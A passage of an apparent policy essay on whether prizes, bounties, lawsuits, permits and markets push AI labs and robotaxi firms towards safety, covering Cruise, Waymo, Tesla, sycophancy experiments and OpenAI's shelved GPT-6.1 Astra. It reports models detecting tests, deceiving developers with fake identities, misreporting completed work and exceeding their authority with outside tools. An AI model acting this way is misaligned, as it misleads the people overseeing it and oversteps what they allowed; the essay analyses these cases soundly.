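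It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the prize, because language models were improving quickly throughout the contest and continued to improve afterwards. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that models found under 20% of the flaws in one standard test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic now scans open-source projects for free. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI started a similar effort, Patch the Planet, in June. AI companies would probably have built good flaw-finders anyway. The contest's clearer contribution was a set of free systems that are cheaper to run and were built to repair flaws as well as find them.

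A contest that paid for finding flaws would be much less useful today. In six months, Anthropic's models produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. Confirmed repairs are now scarcer than reports of flaws, so a sponsor should pay for repairs.

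### Prizes and bounties for safer AI

Prizes for AI safety have been much smaller. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a competition called SafeBench for new benchmarks for measuring AI risks. It attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, an issue of the center's newsletter. That is about $2,500 per submission, while DARPA's prizes came to about $700,000 per team that entered. A good benchmark can take several people months to build, so few teams could have justified the work by the prize alone.

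AgentDojo, which tests whether AI agents can do their jobs while somebody tries to hijack them, won a $50,000 first prize in a Center for AI Safety competition (Invariant Labs, *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition*, 2025). The US government's AI Safety Institute had used AgentDojo to test an Anthropic model three months earlier, so the judges picked something useful, but the award did not cause that use.

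Palisade Research, another nonprofit, offered rewards in August and September 2025 for clear examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine of the 295 submissions were rewarded. The organisers published the winning prompts with any suggestive wording highlighted, since an entrant can make an agent look worse by nudging it. The bounty was meant to raise awareness, and its examples could help a lab recognise a problem, but much more work would be needed to fix it.

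Some sponsors reward research that already exists. Max Harms runs a fund for work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. He gave about two dozen researchers a total of $27,000 in July 2026 and $48,000 in September. He writes in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) that the choices represent only his own perspective, and he did not regard any of the past year's publications he rewarded as a huge leap. A surprise award cannot have motivated the work it rewards, so he hopes to make the prizes regular and large enough for researchers to work towards them.

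Labs also pay outsiders to report faults in their models. This avoids the problem of adoption, because the lab that pays for the report can fix the fault. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems and potential abuse that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Such a jailbreak is a general way past the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI runs this second programme privately and decides what qualifies, so outsiders have little way of knowing how many reports it has paid for or how many faults it has fixed.

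### Why alignment is hard to reward

A vaccine trial measures whether people fall ill, which is what the sponsor cares about. The equivalent for alignment would measure how a model behaves in situations that nobody has anticipated, including ones in which it could get away with causing harm, but judges can only score the situations they think of. If a sponsor paid for the highest score on a test of honesty, entrants could train a model on similar questions without making it honest elsewhere. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted.

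The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tried to avoid this by setting a narrower problem. ARC wants to work out from a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, whether the network would do something dangerous in rare circumstances. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to start with small networks that have random weights and predict each network's average output using limited computation.

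The easiest method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC hoped for methods that calculate the answer from the weights, because sampling would probably miss very rare behaviour. AIcrowd, the company running the contest with ARC, scored each entry by this formula:

score = mean squared error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ computation allowed)

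Lower scores were better. An entry could improve its score by using less computation, but only until it had used half its allowance.

The formula measured accuracy very well, but it could not distinguish the kind of method ARC wanted from the kind it already had. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the best entries in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling. The rules allowed any method. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which they expected to help methods other than sampling. They also banned calculations that their software could not count. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could cheat the count.

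The second phase offered $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the best idea. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awards the prize for ideas at its own discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say ARC is less interested in heavy sampling or code that nobody can decipher. Expert judgement makes it harder to win with a trick, but entrants have to guess what the experts will like. A lab could not yet use even an excellent winning method to tell whether its model was safe, because the method would apply to small, untrained networks. ARC hopes to adapt such methods to trained networks step by step.

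Prizes may work better for faults that researchers can already measure. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten known alignment failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also appeared in larger models and on a test the agents had not been working on, so the agents had not just learned to pass one test. But if AI agents can solve such problems this cheaply, a sponsor may need to pay for little more than computing time. Deciding what to measure would remain the difficult part, and sponsors have no score for judging it.

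### Prize money and a lab's revenue

At its April 2026 rate of $30 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $82 million a day. The table shows how long it would take to bring in each sum.

| Fund or reward | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine commitment | $1.5 billion | 18 days |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | 8.6 hours |
| SafeBench | $250,000 | 4.4 minutes |
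| ARC's contest, both phases | $150,000 | 2.6 minutes |
| Harms's two rounds of awards | $75,000 | 1.3 minutes |
| OpenAI's top biology bounty | $50,000 | 53 seconds |

These prizes were mostly for outsiders. A graduate student might well spend a summer trying to win $50,000, but no lab would change its plans for that much. If a new model brings in $3 billion a year, delaying it by four weeks to fix a safety problem would cost about $230 million in sales, even if no customers moved to a rival. That is revenue, not profit, but it is more than 900 times the whole SafeBench fund.

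*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the commercial reward for releasing a model first as a prize. To offset that reward with a prize for a safer model, a sponsor would have to offer labs hundreds of millions of dollars and would need a way to tell which model was safer.

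## Robotaxis: when a crash can end the business

It would be hard to judge which of two AI models deserved a prize for safety. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are much easier to compare, because researchers can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. In California, a company also needs a state permit before it can put driverless cars on public roads. This hard limit works largely through money, since a company without a permit has nothing to sell. Cruise, Waymo and Tesla have all sold automated driving, and each has faced a different mix of pressures from customers, lawsuits and regulators.

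### What Cruise did not tell regulators

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. After it stopped, its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

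The most detailed account of what followed is a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate, which Cruise filed with one of its regulators (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, but nobody mentioned it at those briefings. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and the questions never came. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, even though senior members of its communications team knew it had not.

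City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon and noticed the second movement at once. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit with immediate effect, saying that the car had responded dangerously to an injured pedestrian and that Cruise had failed to disclose this.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had meant to deceive the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and bad judgement. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. But the firm did criticize its clients, calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

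### Would Cruise have stopped anyway?

The day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He had some grounds for this, because Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the whole fleet ran the same software, so another car in the same position would probably have done the same thing, which is much less true of human drivers.

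Cruise kept its cars on the road for three more weeks, even after Forbes reported a local politician's account of the dragging on October 6 and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 16. It paused driverless service nationwide within three days of losing the California permit. A week later it recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said it had an update that would have kept the car still.

Cruise's leaders had the same engineering analysis, bad publicity and prospect of a lawsuit before California suspended the company's permit on October 24 as they did afterward. The loss of the permit was the main change, so it very probably caused the pause. Without the suspension, Cruise would presumably still have repaired the software eventually, because NHTSA can order a recall, but it would have kept carrying passengers until then. The order applied only in California, so stopping in other states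 was Cruise's choice. Cruise said it wanted to rebuild public trust, and it may also have expected other regulators to follow California.

The suspension hurt Cruise far more than any other penalty. It halted the company's expansion, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff. By comparison, when the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, accused Cruise of withholding information, the company offered $75,000 to settle.

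GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, in December 2024. By then Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 and brought in less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024)), not the crash. But each month without passengers gave Waymo a longer lead and made catching up more expensive. The crash and the suspension probably brought forward a decision that GM might have reached anyway.

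### Waymo's growth and its crash record

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They drove another 100 million in the next six months.

In September 2026 Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

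The result depends on the crash figure for human drivers, which is an estimate. For an earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million Waymo miles, researchers took human crashes from police databases and adjusted for the type of vehicle and the type of road. They also added crashes that nobody had reported to the police, because robotaxi companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers might not. If researchers add too many, Waymo looks safer than it is. But even if the true human figure were only half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

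The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results were favourable except in Austin. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data is much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. That is a reason to doubt the exact 68% figure, but untidy records alone can't easily explain a threefold difference.

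Insurance claims are another way to check Waymo's safety. Crash counts include collisions that were not Waymo's fault, whereas liability claims show how often people sought compensation from the company. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared Waymo's claims with those of human drivers in the same postal areas. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles, and its second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In the second study, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 and 26 (Waymo, 2024).

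| Comparison | Waymo miles | What the researchers counted | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re, all drivers | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% fewer |
| Swiss Re, all drivers | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |
| Swiss Re, drivers of the newest cars | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 86% fewer |
| Swiss Re, drivers of the newest cars | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 90% fewer |
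| IIHS | about 50 million | Crashes | 68% fewer |
| Waymo | 271 million | Injury crashes | 82% fewer |

A new robotaxi is more fairly compared with the newest human-driven cars, which have features such as automatic braking. Two injury claims are too few for a precise rate, and with four, the reduction against all drivers would have been 85%. Waymo took part in both of Swiss Re's studies. The IIHS study is the most independent of the three and the least favorable to Waymo, though it counted a different kind of crash.

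### Banned from the freeway without an injury

On November 11, 2026, the DMV amended Waymo's permit to keep its cars off California's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101.

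Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too, the second halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It could still carry passengers on city streets. By the end of the month it had also announced two safety recalls, one before it had a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

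A lawsuit could have done little about the construction zones, because there was no victim to bring one. The DMV could act on the near miss without calculating what a worse accident might have cost, which a jury would have to do under Weil's proposal for punitive damages. It could also restrict one part of the business and leave the rest alone, which matters because an official who can only shut a company down or do nothing may well do nothing.

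The ban could also lead to more deaths. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways as well as on city streets, passengers who take an ordinary taxi instead face a greater risk. But a good record on city streets is weak evidence that the cars are safe in construction zones at 65 miles an hour, and the DMV had seen the same fault recur after Waymo tried to fix it.

### Tesla's $243 million verdict

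Tesla's best-known lawsuit concerns Autopilot, a system that steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In April 2019 a driver in Florida bent down to look for his phone while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend.

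In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a Model S crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-car site Electrek. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed.

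In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Florida was suing OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT at the time, so its government evidently wanted liability strong enough to restrain OpenAI without discouraging Tesla.

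Tesla has settled several other cases before they reached a jury. In one, over a 2023 crash into a fire engine, a judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the plaintiffs could use Elon Musk's public promises against the company. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that plaintiffs are seeking a total of up to $14.5 billion from Tesla. Plaintiffs usually ask for much more than they get, but a company facing claims that large has good reason to avoid juries.

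Tesla's most visible responses to the verdict have been legal and political. A firm that lobbies for Tesla in Florida recently began working on liability for driver-assistance systems, and a bill to restrict punitive damages against the makers of these systems stalled in the state senate in March. There is little public evidence that the verdict changed how the cars drive.

### Tesla's own robotaxis

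Tesla began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. It later removed the observers from some cars. In July 2026, its AI chief told investors that the cars without observers had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

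Tesla decided what counted as notable. Even if the term covered every crash with an injury, 380,000 miles is too few to prove much. At the human crash rate implied by Waymo's figures, ordinary drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and about a quarter of the time they would have none. Waymo's record covers 700 times as many miles.

More recent reports are less favourable. Tesla's Cybercab, a car designed to work without a driver, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). This count can't be compared with Waymo's crash rate without the number of miles driven. In the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues from federal crash reports that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis have increased faster than the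 cars' mileage. Motorhead is a harsh critic of Tesla, and a small fleet's crash rate can change a lot by chance.

### Customers, lawsuits and permits

There seems to be no good evidence that riders chose Waymo because it was safer, though in San Francisco they had some reason to. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles for Waymo, compared with 58.6 for Cruise's trial service and 63.9 for its full service. These rates are based on only about 14 crashes for Waymo and 44 for Cruise, many of them presumably minor, and Cruise may have driven on harder streets. But a passenger would have had to search regulators' files to learn even this much. Waymo's later growth might reflect its safety record, or just its prices, its comfort and the exit of its main rival.

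Customers would also have done a poor job of protecting the people who were hurt, neither of whom had chosen the car that hit her. The woman in San Francisco was a pedestrian, and Benavides was standing by the road.

Ordinary liability costs are probably too small to shape a robotaxi's design. If an injury claim costs $50,000 on average, the 24 claims Waymo avoided in the Swiss Re study saved it $1.2 million, or less than five cents a mile, while taxi rides cost several dollars a mile. But a single $243 million verdict, spread over Waymo's 271 million miles, would have cost about 90 cents a mile, which could justify much more engineering. A robotaxi company also has more to fear from a jury than Tesla had, because there is no driver to take two-thirds of the blame.

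Cruise and Waymo operated in the same city under the same courts and permit system, and both had rich parent companies, yet Cruise crashed about four times as often. The shared incentives did not bring the two companies to the same standard, so their engineering and management must have mattered a great deal. The permit system protected the public by removing Cruise from the road, but only after a woman had been badly hurt.

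Permits also gave companies a reason to be honest about crashes. A company that fears only lawsuits has a reason to say as little as possible about an accident. Cruise lost its business in California partly because it said too little, and any robotaxi company that read the suspension order would have learned to disclose the worst fact first. This incentive works only if the regulator is likely to find out what a company left out. The DMV found out because other officials had seen the same video.

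### What a general-purpose model lacks

A robotaxi crash happens in seconds, usually in front of witnesses, and the car's cameras record it. Harm from a general-purpose AI model can go unnoticed, as some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models did, or build up over many conversations, as it allegedly did in Soelberg's case.

Waymo builds the driving software and runs the service, so a victim knows whom to sue and the DMV knows whose permit to restrict. When a general-purpose model causes harm, its developer and deployer can blame each other, and it may be impossible to withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

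The mile is the hardest part of robotaxi safety measurement to replace for other AI systems, because it lets researchers compare a small fleet with a large one, and both with human drivers who do the same job. A million conversations with a chatbot might include recipes, medical advice and instructions for running a chemical plant, and no group of humans does all of that work for comparison. Researchers can still calculate a rate for a narrow danger. Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests produced one, and a regulator could require every lab to publish a similar figure. OpenAI's count of the times it lost control of its agents is less useful, because without the number of tests, nobody can tell whether its agents were more dangerous than Anthropic's or were just tested more.

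Robotaxi regulators can also reasonably learn from accidents as they happen, because a single crash injures a few people at most and the company can usually pay for the damage. California let Cruise operate until there was a serious accident, and then stopped it. The same approach would be reckless for an AI model whose first serious accident might kill thousands.

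## Reliability as a selling point, and users who prefer flattery

Robotaxi passengers have little way of knowing which company's cars crash least. A business that uses an AI model learns about its faults sooner, because many of them harm the business. A law firm that cites an invented case has to apologise to a judge, and a shop can lose a day's orders when an AI agent deletes the wrong file. People who use a chatbot for companionship or advice may never notice a bad answer, and may even prefer it to a good one. Commercial pressure could therefore make a lab's models more careful when they serve businesses and more flattering when they serve these users.

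### What care is worth to a business

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI agents. The bold one completes 92% of its tasks but exceeds its instructions in 1% of them. The careful one completes 88% and exceeds its instructions in 0.1%. If each completed task is worth $50, the bold agent brings in an average of $46 per assigned task and the careful one $44, before counting the damage. If exceeding instructions costs the company $1,000 on average, the bold agent is worth only $36 per task and the careful one $43. The careful agent is the better buy whenever that average cost is more than about $222.

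The company can measure this itself. In a trial of 1,000 tasks, the bold agent would go too far about ten times and the careful one about once. But a trial of that size would miss very rare faults, and the company would count only its own losses.

### Do safer models win contracts?

Buyers have reason to care about errors. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, nearly a third of respondents reported bad consequences from inaccurate AI output. This shows that errors are common, but it doesn't show that buyers choose suppliers whose AI makes fewer of them. There seems to be no good independent survey showing that safety decides who wins contracts.

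Market share is more suggestive. Anthropic advertises its caution more than its rivals do and sells mainly to businesses. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, up from 12% in 2023, while OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27%. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than doubled between February and April 2026.

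Businesses may instead have chosen Claude because it was better at the work. Menlo found that Anthropic's lead was widest in coding, where its models scored well and a business can easily see whether the program runs. Accuracy is part of both reliability and capability, since a model that can solve harder problems usually makes fewer mistakes on easy ones. Staying within instructions is easier to separate from capability, because a more capable agent can find more ways to exceed them. A convincing test would compare sales of two equally capable models that differed in how often they exceeded their instructions.

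Buyers could look for this difference in system cards, the technical documents that labs publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users about its coding, and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

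The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real work. Both results could be correct, since the tests differed, but a buyer would have trouble telling which model was more obedient. The tests can also change between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one called "Blocker Deception", which is not among the earlier card's headings.

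### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many businesses buy a model from a lab and build their own product on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses game theory to work out how much each side would spend on safety if it cared only about profit. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same model to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the lab's does not.

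The lab first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Next, each agency decides whether to pay for more safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. Each side anticipates the later steps.

An agency's cost of serving a customer, including the expected cost of accidents, is

*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*ʳ)ˢ,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is how much imperfect training costs the agency, *k* is the agency's own safety data and *n* is the lab's. The exponent *r* is between 0 and 1, because general data from the lab is less useful to a travel agency than data about travel. The exponent *s* is how quickly more data reduces accidents.

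When *s* = 1, each agency adds data until its total, *k* + *n*ʳ, reaches the square root of *A* × *b* ÷ *c*. The price of a unit of the agency's data is *c*, and *A* is how much the agency's profit rises when its cost per customer falls. If the lab has already supplied that much data, the agency adds none.

Much of *A* comes at the other agencies' expense, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can expand and take their customers. The agency still counts all of *A* as a gain. If the agencies could agree to maximise their joint profit with the lab, they would ignore customers who moved from one agency to another, and would spend less on safety.

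The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five agencies, assuming that *s* = 1 and that the agencies add at least some data of their own. Similarity ranges from 0, when customers see the agencies' services as unrelated, to 1, when they see them as identical.

| Similarity of services | Safety data per agency (first row = 100) | Compared with the level best for industry profit | Compared with the level best for market welfare |
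|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 89 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 86 | 91% more | 9% more |

In these examples, the agencies invest less as their services become more alike, because competition also reduces the profit they can protect. They overspend by a growing margin only because the level that would maximise joint profit falls even faster, so the third column does not show that fierce competition makes products safer. The 9% in the last row does not mean that customers get too much safety, because market welfare adds customers' benefits to industry profit but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

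The lab's problem is different, in that its safety training helps all five agencies but it receives only part of the benefit through fees, which it negotiates after it has paid for the training. If it wins half of the gain in each negotiation, *r* is 0.5 and the agencies pay by subscription, the lab collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. If it charges by the amount of text processed, the figure falls to about 18% in the middle row's market. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid the lab to do more, but each negotiates alone.

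In the model, this mostly wastes money, because each agency makes up the lab's shortfall and reaches the same total. Real agencies may be unable to do that. A travel company can train a chatbot on its cancellation rules, but it probably can't stop a frontier model from lying about what it has done. For faults like that, too little effort by the lab would make the product less safe for everybody.

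In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety can increase the total invested in making each agency's chatbot safe, and never reduces it. If the minimum applies to the lab's model, the agencies may add less data of their own. But a very strict minimum might cost so much that agencies stop using the model or the lab leaves the market. Larger fines for accidents also increase safety investment, as do subsidies, which the government has to fund.

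The model helps explain why labs' business customers might demand more safety than labs would choose to provide. But Tsoy did not test it against data, and it covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. It also includes only one lab, so it cannot predict whether several labs would compete to be safer.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that commercial incentives can make AI safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a responsible practice and gains staff or customers as a result, which gives its rivals a reason to copy the practice. The lab also publishes its safety techniques so that others can use them. Amodei accepts that competition also pushes labs to cut corners, but he thinks the incentive to adopt responsible practices is strong and that people underestimate it.

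His main evidence comes from hiring. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers or the media.

This is plausible, because a few researchers can make a large difference to a frontier lab and they have several employers to choose from. But Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, and he does not name the practices or the companies. A rival may also be interested in a practice without adopting it. A fair test would take one practice with a clear starting date and check whether labs that had lost candidates over it adopted it sooner than labs that had not, but this would require hiring records that only the labs have.

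Even then, somebody would have to rule out other causes, because labs read about the same accidents and face many of the same laws. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. If two labs publish similar safety documents, competition or the law could be the reason. Political pressure can also spread a practice. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the accord is not a case of a rival copying Anthropic to win staff.

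The copying problem that Friedman describes also applies, because a company that cared only about profit would prefer to keep its best safety methods secret. The race to the top therefore depends partly on leaders who want safer AI for its own sake, and Amodei claims Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for that reason. He also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation as well, so even he does not think the race is enough.

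### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

Consumers gave OpenAI a different signal in 2025. On April 25, the company updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users soon posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In early May the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the new signal weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

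Users made the opposite complaint in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Many found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them, and acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. About a week after launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and reported that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

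A chatbot can be friendly and still disagree with users, but in practice it may be hard to train for both. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical information and correcting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness.

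The two episodes show how quickly OpenAI responds to complaints, but not how many customers wanted flattery. People who loved GPT-4o had more reason to post about it than people who were content with GPT-5. Very few people still chose GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, though by then only paying customers could choose it.

OpenAI's business market may also have limited what it offered consumers. In March 2026 the company shelved the erotic mode that Altman had promised adults the previous October. It was worried about emotional dependence and children getting access, but it was also concentrating on business users and programmers, and its investors saw the mode as a distraction from more profitable work.

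### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested whether people prefer a flattering model. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, they randomly assigned people to a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Some read replies about an imagined quarrel, while others discussed a real conflict from their own lives.

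People who got the sycophantic replies became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies as better, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. People answered right after a single session, so the results do not show whether they would keep using the model for months. But the results do suggest that a company that maximised satisfaction ratings would make its chatbot worse for some users.

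María Victoria Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) found that people used a flattering model less than an ordinary one. The 100 participants answered factual questions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them, and they could check the model's answers. When they were later free to stop using the model, those with ordinary ChatGPT used it 94% of the time and those with the flattering version 58%.

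The difference probably comes from what people could check. Carro's participants could discover that the flattering model was wrong, but nobody could look up who was to blame for a quarrel with a friend. A business that uses a model to write software can usually find out about its mistakes, because bad code eventually fails. Someone asking a chatbot about their marriage, or about a belief that their family is spying on them, has less chance of finding out that the answer is wrong.

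Sycophancy also violates the assumption in Tsoy's model that accidents cost the company that sells the product. If customers enjoy the fault, *b* is zero, and a company that cares only about profit spends nothing on fixing it. Such a company would have a reason to fix it only if customers later recognised the harm or somebody else imposed the cost, as the families suing over self-harm are trying to do.

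### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse in alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its authority (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October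 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). These changes may be related, because an agent that tries harder to finish a job is more likely to bypass an obstacle its user deliberately put there.

GPT-6.1 therefore shows that capability can rise while reliability falls. A business that judged models by the quality of their finished work might have preferred it to GPT-6 until an agent reported passing a test that had never been run.

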